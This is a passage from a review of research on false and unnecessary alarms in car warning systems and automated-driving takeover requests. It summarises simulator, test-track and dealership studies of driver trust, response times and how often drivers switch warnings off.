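The share of clips with a hazard also fell from 100% to 50% between the experiments, which could itself have slowed responses, because people respond more slowly when they are less sure that there will be anything to respond to. The experiments therefore don't establish that people tolerate missing warnings but not false ones. The participants were also alert, had no other task and found most of the hazards unaided, so warnings could help them only a little.

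Distracted drivers can benefit from a much less reliable system. In Lees and Lee's simulator experiment, only 29% of the warnings from two of the systems signalled a real threat. Drivers who were busy with a touch-screen still released the accelerator sooner in critical situations with either system than with no warnings. A single break-even point is therefore unlikely to hold for every driver. A driver watching a film has more to gain from an unreliable warning than an attentive driver does, but is also less able to tell when the warning is wrong.

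### Collision warnings in manual driving

In *Alarm mistrust in automobiles*, Bliss and Acton (2003) had 70 people drive a simulator with collision alarms that were 50%, 75% or 100% reliable. Drivers responded to the alarms and swerved significantly better when the alarms were more reliable. Results were similar when the same people heard alarms that seemed to come from a particular direction rather than from the console. But even perfectly reliable alarms did not prevent all the collisions, so mistrust was not the only cause of collisions.

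Other experiments suggest that the harm depends on how easily the driver can check the alarm. In *Effects of Single versus Multiple Warnings on Driver Performance*, Cummings, Kilgore and colleagues (2007) had 40 people drive a simulator while doing sums on a screen inside the car. The warnings covered four events: a threat ahead, a drift out of the lane to the left, a drift to the right, and a vehicle approaching fast from behind. Each person completed one drive in which three-quarters of the 32 warnings were true and one in which a quarter were.

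Drivers responded to threats ahead and lane drifts about equally fast in both drives. But in the drive with mostly false alarms, they took longer to respond to the vehicle behind, and the share of correct responses to this warning fell from 86% to 58%. The size of this drop is uncertain because the simulator could not classify about a fifth of the responses to that vehicle. The difference is probably because drivers could see the other dangers through the windscreen almost at once, but had to check a mirror for the vehicle behind. If this explanation is right, false alarms could also weaken responses to takeover requests, which are similarly hard to check.

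Cummings and colleagues also found almost the opposite of the cry-wolf effect. Drivers correctly took no action after 98.3% of false alarms when these were rare, but after only 60.7% when most alarms were false. In the second case, they braked, steered or accelerated needlessly after about two in five false alarms. Drivers also overestimated how well they could spot a false alarm. An unreliable system can therefore lead to needless manoeuvres as well as ignored warnings, and a measure of compliance that counts only responses would not distinguish between them.

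Giving each event its own sound barely changed response times and gave no significant protection against the effects of unreliable alarms. Half the drivers heard the same alarm for every event, while the others heard a different one for each, such as a rumble from the side where the car was leaving its lane. The two groups' average response times were 1.079 and 1.078 seconds. A distinctive sound for emergency takeover requests may therefore do less for drivers' trust than designers hope, although this experiment included only emergencies and no routine handovers.

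According to Song and Wolfe, drivers in some experiments, including Maltz and Shinar's in 2004, complied with warnings at similar rates despite different false-alarm rates. They suggest that the number of false alarms may matter as well as their share. Those experiments gave drivers eight or fewer false alarms in a session, while Song and Wolfe's participants heard at least 20.

*False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles* (Weibull, Lidestam and Prytz, 2023) describes two earlier studies suggesting that the effect of false alarms depends on the share of warnings that are false. In one, drivers aged 18 to 24 changed their behaviour only when more than 60% of collision warnings were false, and drivers over 60 did not change theirs at all. In the other, drivers' behaviour did not change significantly while the system was between 60% and 95% reliable.

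If only the share of warnings that are false matters, a good system can keep the driver's trust indefinitely. If the number of false alarms also matters, drivers will eventually lose patience even with a good system, unless they forget old false alarms about as fast as new ones arrive. A half-hour experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

### Why a visible reason helps

Lees and Lee ran the most direct test of whether drivers forgive alarms they can explain. They divided 64 people into four groups of 16. Everyone drove through a simulated town for about 27 minutes and met the same 17 events. Twelve were harmless, such as a car edging into the lane and stopping, or a parked vehicle straightening up. The other five would have ended in a collision if the driver had done nothing.

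One group had no warnings, and a second had warnings only for the five real threats. The third group got those warnings plus an unnecessary alarm at each harmless event. The fourth group got the same number of extra alarms as the third, but 100 metres before or after the harmless events, where they seemed to have no cause. The third and fourth systems were therefore equally inaccurate, with only 5 of 17 warnings responding to real threats.

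| Warning system | Real warnings | Extra alarms | Average trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5 | None | 3.3 |
| With unnecessary alarms | 5 | 12 with a visible reason | 3.8 |
| With false alarms | 5 | 12 with no visible reason | 2.5 |

Drivers braked after 82% of the unnecessary alarms and 35% of the false ones, but some were probably braking in response to the event rather than the alarm. Their responses to four of the real threats are a better test, because all three systems gave the same warning there. Drivers who had received false alarms braked less often than those who had received unnecessary ones, slowed down less, and had to swerve more. They behaved much like drivers with no warning system.

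Drivers in the unnecessary-alarm group braked at these threats even more often than those with the accurate system. They may have learned from the extra alarms to watch for cars pulling out. They had also heard more than three times as many warnings as the accurate group, so practice may have helped. At the fifth threat, when a parked car suddenly pulled out, none of the systems made a significant difference, presumably because it happened too fast.

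Lees and Lee explain the results by what drivers can learn from each kind of alarm. False and unnecessary alarms are equally strong signs that the system performs poorly, since neither helps the driver avoid anything. But unnecessary alarms can also show drivers how the system works. After a few of them, the driver knows that it detects cars at the edge of the lane and tends to err on the side of warning about them, so the next alarm suggests where to look. False alarms occur at random, so they give no such clue and may suggest that the sensors are faulty.

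Naujoks and colleagues found the same difference in compliance nine years later. This is somewhat reassuring, because Lees and Lee's groups were too small to reveal any but large effects. Song and Wolfe add that the difference depends on how people interpret the alarm. On a continuous drive, people can often imagine a reason for it, such as a car that has since turned off. In a short video clip, they can see that nothing happened, which might be why the beeps lost their value so completely.

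This is another argument for including the reason in a takeover request. The idea is old, and Breznitz devoted a chapter of *Cry Wolf* to attempts to restore credibility by explaining false alarms. But an explanation the driver can see is wrong, such as "obstacle ahead" on an empty road, would probably damage credibility further.

Lees and Lee warn that drivers may come to find unnecessary alarms annoying over a longer period, and suggest that drivers might be less tolerant of them if told that the system warned only of imminent danger. A takeover request implies similar urgency, since it signals that the car needs help now.

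### First impressions and recovery

A false alarm might weaken a driver's response to later warnings more if it is the first alarm the driver hears. Weibull, Norell and colleagues tested this in 2026 with alerts telling drivers to make way for an ambulance or police car. The alerts are based on the emergency vehicle's most probable route, so they are false whenever it turns off unexpectedly.

Eighty people drove a simulated three-lane motorway at 120 km/h on cruise control. Each received three alerts, either spoken or shown on the instrument panel, about 18 seconds before an emergency vehicle was due to pass at 165 km/h. One of the three alerts was false and ended after 18 seconds with no vehicle passing. The false alert came first for half the drivers and after a true one for the rest. The researchers calculated how many seconds each driver held up the emergency vehicle.

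| Order of alerts | After 11 minutes | After 19 minutes | After 27 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, false, true | 1.58 s delay | False alert | 3.6 s delay |
| False, true, true | False alert | 8.45 s delay | 3.95 s delay |

Drivers who had already received a false alert held up the emergency vehicle for 8.45 seconds at their first true alert, compared with 1.58 seconds for the others. By the final alert, the difference had shrunk to about a third of a second and was no longer significant. A single true alert seems to have undone most of the false alert's effect.

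Weibull and colleagues conclude that drivers cope well with a false alarm if they have already experienced a true one, and that the proportion of false alarms probably matters more than their order. The last column fits this. By then both groups had received one true and one false alert, and the drivers whose latest alert was false were not clearly slower. This also counts against the idea that people simply react to the latest alert.

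The experiment cannot show how complete the recovery was, because every driver received a false alert. The small gap at the end could mean that both groups trusted the system fully again, or that both trusted it a little less than they would have without false alerts. The true-first group's delay rose from 1.58 to 3.6 seconds after its false alert, though the rise was not significant.

Tiredness or inattention, rather than distrust, may also explain some of the 8.45 seconds. The true-first group met its first emergency vehicle after 11 minutes and the false-first group after 19, and several participants complained of boredom after about 20 minutes on the straight road. However, the same drivers did better at 27 minutes, when they should have been even more bored.

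The 2023 experiment, by an overlapping team, is useful because it included drivers who received only true alerts. It had 110 participants and used a similar motorway, but measured how long drivers took to leave the lane after the emergency vehicle came into view. At the second event, drivers whose first alert was false took 17.87 seconds to move over and those whose first alert was true took 17.12 seconds, a difference that was not significant. This comparison is fairer than the one in the later study because both groups had been driving for the same time, and it gives little sign that a false first alert leaves a lasting bad impression.

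At the third event, however, drivers who had received only true alerts moved over after 14.24 seconds, compared with 18.25 seconds for those who had received at least one false alert. Drivers got faster with each true alert, and those in the false-alert groups had met fewer emergency vehicles. Their slower response may therefore be partly due to less practice, as well as more reason to doubt the alerts.

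Both experiments provide evidence that false alerts weaken drivers' responses to later warnings, but they differ on when this effect appears. The groups were small once the researchers had divided them by the order of alerts, and the experiments used different measures. The 2023 visual alert was also in English and only advised Swedish drivers to be cautious, which may have weakened the warnings.

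Emergency-vehicle alerts also let a doubtful driver simply wait until the ambulance appears in the mirror. A driver who doubts a takeover request can look up, but may see no reason for it. Drivers may also recover more slowly from false takeover requests. Those in the simulator got their next true alert eight minutes after the first, while the owner of a capable Level 3 car might wait weeks for another real emergency.

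If first impressions do matter, carmakers could influence them by having new owners practise first on planned handovers, which are nearly always necessary. Owners would then experience several true requests before their first false alarm.

### Can a more urgent sound repair the damage?

One remedy for drivers who have begun to ignore warnings is to make the warnings more urgent. The probability-matching experiment used alarms at three levels of urgency, signalled by green, yellow and red lights and matching cockpit sounds. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), a dissertation that also reports on 138 students and the same three reliability levels, found that more critical alarms had significant but modest effects on how often, how fast and how accurately people responded. Bliss, Dunn and Fuller (1995) then tested whether urgency could counter the cry-wolf effect and found that it helped.

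*Use of auditory icons as emergency warnings* (Graham, 1999) compared conventional collision warnings with sounds that have an obvious meaning on the road, such as a car horn. Drivers reacted faster to sounds like the horn, but they also braked more often in response to false alarms.

These findings are compatible. Before acting on a warning, a driver needs a certain amount of evidence that it is real, much as the car's detector has a threshold for sounding it. An urgent sound probably lowers the driver's threshold. Drivers then respond more often to both real hazards and false alarms, because the sound doesn't help them tell the two apart.

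If 1 takeover request in 11 is real, and a harsher sound raises a driver's response rate from 60% to 80% for real and false requests alike, the driver will answer ten extra false requests for every extra real one. The harsher sound could still be worthwhile at Level 3, where ignoring a real request may be disastrous and a calm but needless takeover does little harm. It is harder to justify for a collision warning that makes people brake hard in traffic.

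The benefit may also fade as drivers learn how often the new alarm is false. A harsh alarm that is mostly false could come to seem no more urgent than the gentle one it replaced. A designer who makes the sound harsher each time drivers lose trust could therefore end up with a warning that drivers both dislike and ignore.

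## What experiments with false and unnecessary takeover requests found

Results for collision warnings may not hold for takeover requests, which are harder to check and riskier to ignore. Drivers might obey takeover requests even after several false ones, in which case false alarms would reduce compliance less than the collision-warning results suggest. But obeying a takeover request also takes more effort, so a false one could damage trust more than a false collision warning.

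In experiments, drivers mostly kept responding after false requests and lost less trust than one might expect. Failures to issue a needed request did much more harm. However, this evidence comes from less than two hours of driving per person, usually with requests every few minutes.

### An event every minute

*Impact of Road Event Recognition Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles on Driver Trust* (Chen and Liu, 2025) compared false and missing takeover requests in a driving simulator. The 60 drivers, aged 20 to 30, had no experience of automated cars. Each completed six drives of about 18 minutes at 70 km/h over two sessions. One group searched a tablet for a Q among 99 Os when they judged it safe, while the other had no second task.

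Each drive contained 15 events, about one a minute. At some events an obstacle blocked the lane and the driver had to take over and change lanes, while at others the road was clear. In each drive the system made only one kind of error, either requesting a takeover on a clear road or failing to request one at an obstacle. It made one, three or six errors per drive, so it was right at 93%, 80% or 60% of events. These percentages include clear stretches where the system correctly made no request, so they understate the share of requests that were false. In drives with six false requests, that share was at least 40%.

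After a false request, drivers were 0.14 seconds faster at the next takeover than otherwise, but the difference was not significant. After a miss, they were 0.41 seconds slower, which was significant. The test statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for the effect of a false request from about 0.44 seconds faster to 0.16 seconds slower. A large average delay is therefore unlikely under these conditions, since a car at 70 km/h travels only about 3 metres in 0.16 seconds.

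Drivers also rated their trust from 0 to 100 after each event. At the two lower levels of reliability, they trusted the system significantly more when its errors were false requests than when they were misses. Correct requests later in the drive raised trust slightly, but not to the level of the most reliable system.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found the opposite with an automated monitoring aid, where false alarms did more harm than misses. The consequences of a miss probably explain the difference, since a miss left Chen and Liu's drivers heading for an obstacle without a warning.

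It is harder to explain why misses slowed the next takeover, because a driver whom the car has just failed to warn should watch the road more closely and respond sooner. Chen and Liu argue that misses left drivers less ready to take over, especially when they were multitasking. The delay was longest for drivers using the tablet with the 93% system, who took 6.09 seconds after a miss and 4.52 seconds after a correct request. They may have come to depend on a system that was almost always right, but each had only one miss in that drive.

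These results are weak evidence about rare false requests. At one false request every five hours, the rate in the earlier illustration, a driver would take 30 hours to hear six. Chen and Liu's drivers could hear six in about nine minutes, with real requests mixed in. Weibull and colleagues found that one true alert undid most of the effect of a false one, so the real requests may have restored the drivers' trust before its loss could affect their behaviour. The drivers had also learned about the possible errors beforehand and knew that something would happen every minute. The experiment is a good test of whether a false request disrupts a takeover soon afterwards, but it cannot show how quickly a driver would put down a phone after three false requests in a month and no real ones.

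### Four false requests out of eight

In *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues, 2022), students in a simulated Level 3 car played Tetris on a tablet until the car issued a takeover request for hazards such as deer, roadworks or a bus that stopped suddenly.

A control group of 16 students got eight real requests. For another 22, the second, third, fifth and sixth requests were false. For the remaining 21, the car gave no request at the second, third, fifth and sixth hazards. Every 25 seconds, the students rated their trust in the car from 0 to 10.

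Average trust was 7.97 in the control group, 7.70 in the group with false requests and 5.60 in the group with misses. Trust did not differ significantly between the control and false-request groups, even though half the requests in the false-request group were false. The miss group trusted the car significantly less than either of the other groups.

Two features of the experiment may have protected trust from the false requests. The first request was always real, and the researchers had told the students in the false-request group that the car might give false alarms, so the errors were not a surprise. Averaging the frequent ratings could also have hidden a sharp drop in trust just after each false request, because the ratings also covered long stretches of uneventful driving.

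There is some evidence for such brief drops in trust. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) found that takeovers and malfunctions lowered trust temporarily, and that it recovered as people kept driving without errors. Giving drivers transparent information beforehand could prevent the decline. If so, experiments that explain the errors in advance may underestimate how much trust an owner who has not read the manual loses after a false request.

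Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2019) obtained similar results in *A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving* with hazard alarms, which did not always require the driver to take over. Nineteen students each completed 16 three-minute drives with four hazards in each. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average trust was 3.51 when every alarm worked, 3.29 with an extra false alarm at the start and 3.44 with one near the end. Trust was significantly lower only when all four alarms were missing, at 3.18.

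Students reacted differently to the same error. In the 76 drives with an early false alarm, trust fell within ten seconds in 17 and rose in 11. A student might have taken the alarm as a sign that the car was being careful, or might have been adjusting an earlier rating.

*Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and colleagues, 2023) looked for patterns in these differences. Its data appear to come from the same experiment as the 2022 paper, since both papers describe 74 student recruits, the same simulator and the same eight events. The two papers should therefore count as one experiment, although the 2022 analysis kept 59 of the students and the 2023 analysis kept 70.

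The researchers used a clustering method to sort the 70 students into 31 "believers", whose trust was fairly high and tended to rise, 23 "oscillators", whose trust followed recent events, and 16 "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low or fell. Believers were less troubled by false requests, while disbelievers saw them as severe malfunctions. A small average loss of trust could therefore hide a large loss among a minority of drivers. But the clustering also took into account which errors each student had experienced, so the profiles partly reflect the experimental groups and not just the students' personalities.

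### Asking the driver only to watch

A car that is unsure whether it will need help could first ask the driver to watch the road. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond mere take-over requests*, tested these "monitoring requests", which temporarily turn a Level 3 car into a Level 2 one. The car keeps driving, but the driver has to pay attention in case a takeover request follows. The car can use its map to issue a monitoring request before its sensors detect a hazard, for example when it approaches a pedestrian crossing.

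The researchers analysed data from 38 drivers, who played Angry Birds or Candy Crush on a tablet in a simulator. In one drive, the car approached five zebra crossings at 50 km/h and asked the driver to monitor the road 12 seconds before each. At two of the crossings, pedestrians stepped out from behind a bus stop or lorry. The car issued a takeover request five seconds before it would have hit them, and the automation switched off. At the other three crossings, nobody appeared and the car drove on. In a comparison drive, the same drivers got only takeover requests.

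Drivers took the wheel and braked sooner when they received monitoring requests, even though three of the five were not followed by a takeover request. They braked 1.86 seconds after the takeover request, compared with 2.30 seconds without a monitoring request. On average, their hands were on the wheel 0.38 seconds before the takeover request, instead of 2.64 seconds after it. They braked needlessly at only one of the 114 empty crossings.

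Drivers also liked the extra requests. On scales from 0 to 100, they rated their confidence in the system at 84 with monitoring requests and 75 without, and their satisfaction at 89 and 81. The satisfaction questionnaire included items on whether the system was annoying or irritating. Of the 38 drivers, 31 preferred the version with monitoring requests.

The monitoring requests that led to no takeover in this experiment were unnecessary rather than false, because drivers could see the crossing and understand why the car had issued them. Responding also took little effort, since drivers only had to look up from a game. The comparison shows that seven seconds of extra notice helped enough to outweigh any harm from three unnecessary requests, but it does not show that those requests were harmless. Testing that would have required another drive in which every monitoring request led to a takeover.

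Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Compliance with Monitoring Requests, Biomechanical Readiness, and Take-Over Performance*, looked for such harm in video from the same experiment. They examined the seven seconds after each monitoring request and, following Breznitz, recorded whether drivers prepared, how soon and how fully. A driver could prepare by putting down the tablet, touching the wheel, or moving a foot closer to the brake.

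Every driver looked up after every monitoring request, on average starting after 0.70 seconds. Hands started moving after 2.13 seconds and feet after 3.17, when they moved at all. But preparation with the hands and feet tended to fall after an empty request and rise after a real takeover. The researchers compared drivers at their third monitoring request:

| Experience at the first two crossings | Prepared their hands | Prepared a foot |
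|---|---|---|
| Two takeovers | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 |
| No takeovers | 3 of 6 | 0 of 4 |

If experience made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the expected direction about one time in four for the hands and one time in 70 for the feet. The result for the feet is therefore more persuasive, though it still comes from only eight people.

The loss of preparation could delay braking. At the second takeover, the nine drivers with a foot over the brake pressed it after 1.20 seconds, compared with 2.00 seconds for the 12 whose feet were far from the pedals. Cautious drivers might both prepare more and brake sooner, which may explain some of this difference.

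After one or two empty requests, a few drivers also finished something in the game before looking up, or returned to it before reaching the crossing. Zhang and colleagues expect this to get worse on longer drives. No driver in their analysis had more than two empty requests in a row, and after each one drivers may have thought the next request was more likely to be real. Lu and colleagues also cite a study by Tijerina and co-workers in which frequent notices that the car's confidence level was falling produced a cry-wolf effect when drivers rarely needed to act.

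The drivers kept trusting the takeover request, which had always been correct. In a final drive, the car gave a monitoring request as usual but no takeover request when the pedestrians stepped out. Three of the 38 drivers hit them, despite having their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. All three later said they had been relying on the takeover request. The other 35 braked 2.37 seconds after the pedestrians appeared, compared with 1.82 seconds at their second takeover with a request.

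These results suggest that drivers judge the two requests separately. Designers could then use monitoring requests for uncertain situations and takeover requests only when the evidence is strong. But drivers who trust the takeover request completely may wait for it while watching a hazard approach.

### Unfounded and missing requests on a test track

The German vehicle-testing company DEKRA and Dresden University of Technology (TU Dresden) have run two experiments in real cars at the Lausitzring, a test track in eastern Germany. They appear to be separate studies, because the first had 36 participants and the second 49, their procedures differed, and TU Dresden announced after the first that another study was being planned on trust in the technology.

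DEKRA's *Multitasking Has Its Limits* (2022) describes the first experiment. Participants rode around the track at up to 50 km/h, some while doing a visual task on a tablet. After several uneventful laps, an experimenter in the back seat triggered one false takeover request and, at other points, three dangerous errors without a request. In these, the car crossed a stop line, drifted into the opposite lane or swerved to avoid an obstacle that didn't exist.

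Everyone took over successfully after the false request, with or without the tablet. When the car made an error without requesting a takeover, 58% to 89% of the participants with the tablet failed to take over in time, depending on the error. Among those without the tablet, who had nothing else to do, 24% to 61% failed.

DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024) describes the second experiment, which compared an unexplained request with one that drivers could understand. Participants believed the car was driving itself, but a safety driver was controlling it with a joystick from behind a low partition. The participants read, answered e-mails or did something else of their choice. After several laps, some got a takeover request with no apparent cause, while the others got one with a "sensor malfunction" warning on the display. A few minutes later,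 the car drifted towards oncoming traffic without warning.

After the unexplained request, participants spent about 44% of the time watching the traffic and the car's controls, up from 35% before, or about 54 seconds more in the ten minutes analysed. The explained request had a similar effect. Trust in the car's reliability fell overall, but not significantly more after the unexplained request than after the explained one. The explanation on the display therefore made little difference, although one request may be too few to show the benefit of explanations that Lees and Lee's results suggest.

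Participants took an average of 5.1 seconds to put their hands on the wheel after a request. This would use up most of a seven-second time budget and is almost twice the 2.64 seconds in Lu and colleagues' simulator. When the car drifted without a warning, nobody took over in time, and only six people stopped it from leaving its lane completely. Afterwards, participants spent 54% of the time watching the traffic and the controls. If Chen and Liu's drivers reacted to misses in the same way, inattention to the road is unlikely to explain their slower takeovers.

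Each participant in the two DEKRA experiments got only one request, so the results show how people respond to a first false request, before they have any reason to doubt the car. Neither experiment tested whether a false request weakened the response to a later real one.

### Comparing the results

In this table, "empty" requests are monitoring requests that led to no takeover. The two rows on monitoring requests describe the same experiment.

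| Source | People analysed | False or empty requests | Effect on trust | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Liu | 60 recruited | At least 7%, 20% or 40%, depending on the drive | Less damage than from misses | Next takeover 0.14 s faster, not significant |
| Ayoub and colleagues | 59 | 4 of 8 | 7.70 out of 10, compared with 7.97 in the control group, not significant | No comparison of takeover times |
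| Sheng and colleagues | 19 | 1 of 5 hazard alarms | 3.29 or 3.44 out of 5, compared with 3.51, not significant | Trust was the main measure |
| Lu and colleagues | 38 | 3 of 5 monitoring requests | Higher than without monitoring requests | Braked 0.44 s sooner |
| Zhang and colleagues | Up to 37 | 3 of 5 monitoring requests | Not analysed | All looked up, but preparation tended to fall after empty requests |
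| DEKRA, 2022 | 36 | The only request | Not reported | All took over |
| DEKRA, 2024 | 49 | The only request, for one of two groups | Fell overall, with no clear difference between groups | Time spent watching rose from 35% to about 44% |

Most of the participants were young, and those in the simulators were in no danger. The table includes both requests to take over and requests only to pay attention. Even so, no row shows that false requests clearly slowed a later takeover.

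*Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (2023) measured 30 participants' trust by how many takeover requests they complied with. They complied more often when the car's assistant was reliable and transparent. Errors may therefore affect whether drivers respond at all. An average takeover time would not show this effect if it left out drivers who never took over.

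### Why trust can fall while takeover time stays the same

Drivers can distrust a takeover request and still have good reason to obey it. If a driver thinks that ignoring a real request is 1,000 times as bad as taking over needlessly, obeying is the better choice as long as more than about 1 request in 1,000 is real. A driver who once believed that almost every request was real, and now believes that only 1 in 11 is, should therefore still obey. Ignoring a collision warning is usually less harmful, so a smaller loss of trust could change how drivers respond to it.

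This explains why doubtful drivers take over, but not why they do it just as fast. Part of the answer may be that distrust has two opposite effects on speed, which could cancel out. Doubtful drivers may hesitate when a request sounds, but they also look at the road more between requests, so they have less to work out when one comes. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, similarly note that a reliable system promotes trust but may impair people's monitoring.

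Practice can also hide a loss of trust, because each false request makes the driver rehearse finding the wheel and checking the traffic. In the drive with monitoring requests, Lu and colleagues' participants braked 0.24 seconds sooner at their second takeover than at their first. A similar gain could mask a small delay caused by doubt. Practice would matter less for an owner who gets a request every few weeks and has time to forget in between.

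Takeover time also covers only part of the response. Zhang and colleagues' drivers still looked up promptly on average when they had stopped preparing their feet, so a study that measured only their eyes would have missed this. Drivers can also take over promptly and still get closer to a crash. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, analysed real-road takeovers from Level 2 cars, including 2,031 in which the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the automation disengaged than in the five seconds before.

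Wang and Zhou describe the road and test-track studies of takeover requests as small and scripted. Their own recordings come from everyday driving but do not include a test of false requests, and drivers often take over from Level 2 systems without being asked. To find out whether false requests eventually slow drivers down, researchers would need to follow the same owners for months and record how often they look at the road, how fully they prepare and how they drive after taking over. With long gaps between requests, drivers would get less practice and might watch the road less closely, so they would have less to offset any hesitation caused by false requests.

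## How drivers silence, switch off or avoid warning systems

Unlike participants in a driving experiment, car owners can often turn warnings off. Researchers who checked cars at US dealerships found that many owners had switched off their lane warnings. Fewer had done so when the system vibrated, steered the car back into its lane or had its switch in a menu. UN rules let drivers switch off the automation but not the takeover requests alone, so a driver who can't stand the requests may stop using the automation.

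### From irritation to disuse

A driver irritated by a warning can tolerate it, adjust it or, more drastically, switch off the feature. Adjusting it might mean turning off the sound but keeping the light, or raising the speed at which the warning starts. In a car that drives itself part of the time, the most drastic response is to stop using the automation. Giving up a system that could have helped is known as disuse. Drivers don't necessarily try the milder responses first, since pressing an "off" button may be quicker than finding the volume setting.

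Annoyance can also lead drivers to behave as the designer wanted. *Stay within the lines* (2017), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, describes a study of 40 teenagers who drove Hondas with several warning systems for 14 weeks. For 20 of them, the warnings were on for the middle eight weeks. About 73% of all logged warnings were for leaving the lane, often because the driver had changed lanes on purpose without signalling. While the warnings were on, unsignalled lane departures fell by more than a third. These drivers seem to have learned to silence the warning by using the indicator.

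Other drivers turn the systems off. In surveys, owners who had done this with their lane systems typically called them distracting and unnecessary, according to The Day's *Drivers often turn off lane departure systems out of irritation*. Ian Reagan, a scientist at IIHS, said the alerts can go off fairly often in ordinary driving when there is no danger nearby. So the owners were complaining partly about needless warnings, not just unpleasant ones.

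### Counts of cars at dealerships

IIHS checked the settings of cars that owners had brought in for service to measure how many drivers switch their systems off. This is more reliable than asking owners, who may not remember or know how their cars are set.

| Study | Cars observed | Lane systems on | Front crash systems on |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, published in 2016 | 184 Hondas | About a third | All but one car |
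| IIHS, published in 2017 | 983 cars from nine makers | 51% | 93% |
| Cox and colleagues, observed in 2023 | More than 2,000 cars from six makers | 87% | 93% for automatic braking |

The first two rows come from IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017) and the newspaper report. The third comes from *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2025), a study of cars from the 2017 to 2023 model years observed around Washington, DC.

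These figures suggest a large rise in use, but the samples differ. The lowest figure comes from a single carmaker. In the 2023 sample, 56% to 99% of lane systems were on, depending on the maker, so a different mix of makers could have changed the average a lot. The two later studies also covered only systems that keep their last setting when the car restarts, so these studies can't show what drivers do when a warning comes back on at every start.

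The contrast between lane and front crash systems is easier to interpret because it appears in every sample. The frequency of warnings probably explains part of it. In the study of teenagers, lane warnings were about nine times as common as forward collision warnings, which made up 8% of the total. But drivers could also turn off most of the lane systems in the 2017 study by pressing a button, unlike the front crash systems. Many newer front crash systems have no off switch, so a high rate of use doesn't necessarily mean that drivers like them.

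### Why more drivers leave lane systems on

Between the 2017 study and the 2023 observations, carmakers made several changes, including replacing sound with vibration in the seat or steering wheel. In the 2017 study, 54% of lane warning systems that vibrated were on, compared with 46% of those that used sound. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) reports that by 2023, four of the six makes either relied mainly on vibration or let drivers choose it. Drivers of the other two makes, which still used lights and sounds, had switched off their lane systems much more often.

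Vibration is unlikely to explain most of the rise, though. Use rose by 36 percentage points, but if the gap between vibration and sound was still eight points, replacing every sound with a vibration would have raised use by at most eight. The gap may have been larger by 2023, but the makers also differed in other ways.

Systems also shifted from warning the driver to steering the car. Systems that only warned were the most common kind in the earlier study and the least likely to be on. By 2023 they made up 1% of the sample. In 76% of the cars, the system was set to steer gently back towards the lane, and in another 11% the owner had only the warning on. Most of the drivers in the 87% therefore accept a steering correction, which is weak evidence that they would accept a beep.

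The third change was to move the switch from a button to a menu. In the 2017 study, the Volvo XC90 was the only model that required several menu steps to turn the system off, and the system was on in 86% of XC90s. By 2023, just over half the cars had the switch in a menu, and Cox and colleagues found that these systems were more likely to be on. But the XC90 also steered itself back into its lane, so the menu may not be the only reason its figure was high.

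Putting the off switch in a menu could raise use without making drivers any happier with the system, because some will give up before they find the setting and others will never learn that it exists. This may still be good for safety, since it stops drivers from permanently switching off a useful system in a moment of irritation. But it means that an "on" setting is poor evidence of acceptance. Aimee Cox, who led the study, credited both less annoying designs and switches that are harder to reach. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to give similar drivers the same car with either a button or a menu, and ask them how annoying they found the system.

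### Speed warnings and the power of the default

The 2023 observations also covered warnings for exceeding the speed limit. Visual warnings were on in 71% of cars, but audible warnings were on in only 14% of the cars that could give them. This is the largest difference between visual and audible warnings in any of the counts, and it fits the evidence that sounds are hard to ignore and easily become annoying.

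The 14% may not measure how many drivers rejected the sound, because some may never have turned it on. IIHS recommends that carmakers deliver cars with speed warnings on, which suggests that some arrive with them off. If so, drivers would leave an audible speed warning off out of the same inertia that makes them leave a lane system on when its switch is in a menu.

Drivers who used the audible warning were more likely to have set it to start at a higher speed than those with only the visual one. They seem to have made the sound tolerable by having it come on less often. IIHS suggests that warnings start by default at 5 or 10 mph over the limit, or preferably at a percentage over it. With a fixed margin of 10 mph, a driver can exceed a 70 mph limit by 14% before the warning starts, but a 25 mph limit by 40%, on streets where pedestrians are more common.

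In a separate IIHS survey of drivers who had never used speeding alerts, 60% said they would find them acceptable. Their answers were about speeding alerts in general, so the 60% does not contradict the 14%.

### What drivers lose by switching off or ignoring a warning

Drivers who switch off lane departure warnings lose a system that prevents crashes. After allowing for differences between drivers, IIHS found that the warnings reduced single-vehicle, sideswipe and head-on crashes by 11%, and injury crashes of these types by 21%. An earlier Swedish study of Volvos found a 53% reduction in relevant injury crashes.

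Switching off could explain the difference. If drivers who keep the warning on have the same risk as those who don't, then

observed reduction = reduction with the warning on × share of drivers who keep it on

If half of drivers keep the warning on, an observed 21% reduction in these injury crashes implies that the warning prevents about 42% of them when it is on. If a third keep it on, the implied reduction is about 63%. The Swedish figure lies between the two. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS similarly estimated that the US results would match the earlier studies if all drivers kept the system on.

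The equation's assumption may be wrong, because drivers who often drift across the lines hear the most warnings and have the most reason to switch them off, but may also benefit most from them. If so, switching the warnings off loses more of their benefit than the equation implies.

Drivers may ignore a warning that is switched on, and checking the car at a dealership would not reveal this. The forward collision warning in the teenagers' cars was a prototype with a higher rate of false warnings than the other systems. Teenagers who received these warnings had about as many close calls with the vehicle ahead as those who did not, and the researchers suspected that they had begun to ignore the system after so many false alerts. They also spent more time following other cars closely while the warnings were on, perhaps because they relied on the system to warn them when to brake.

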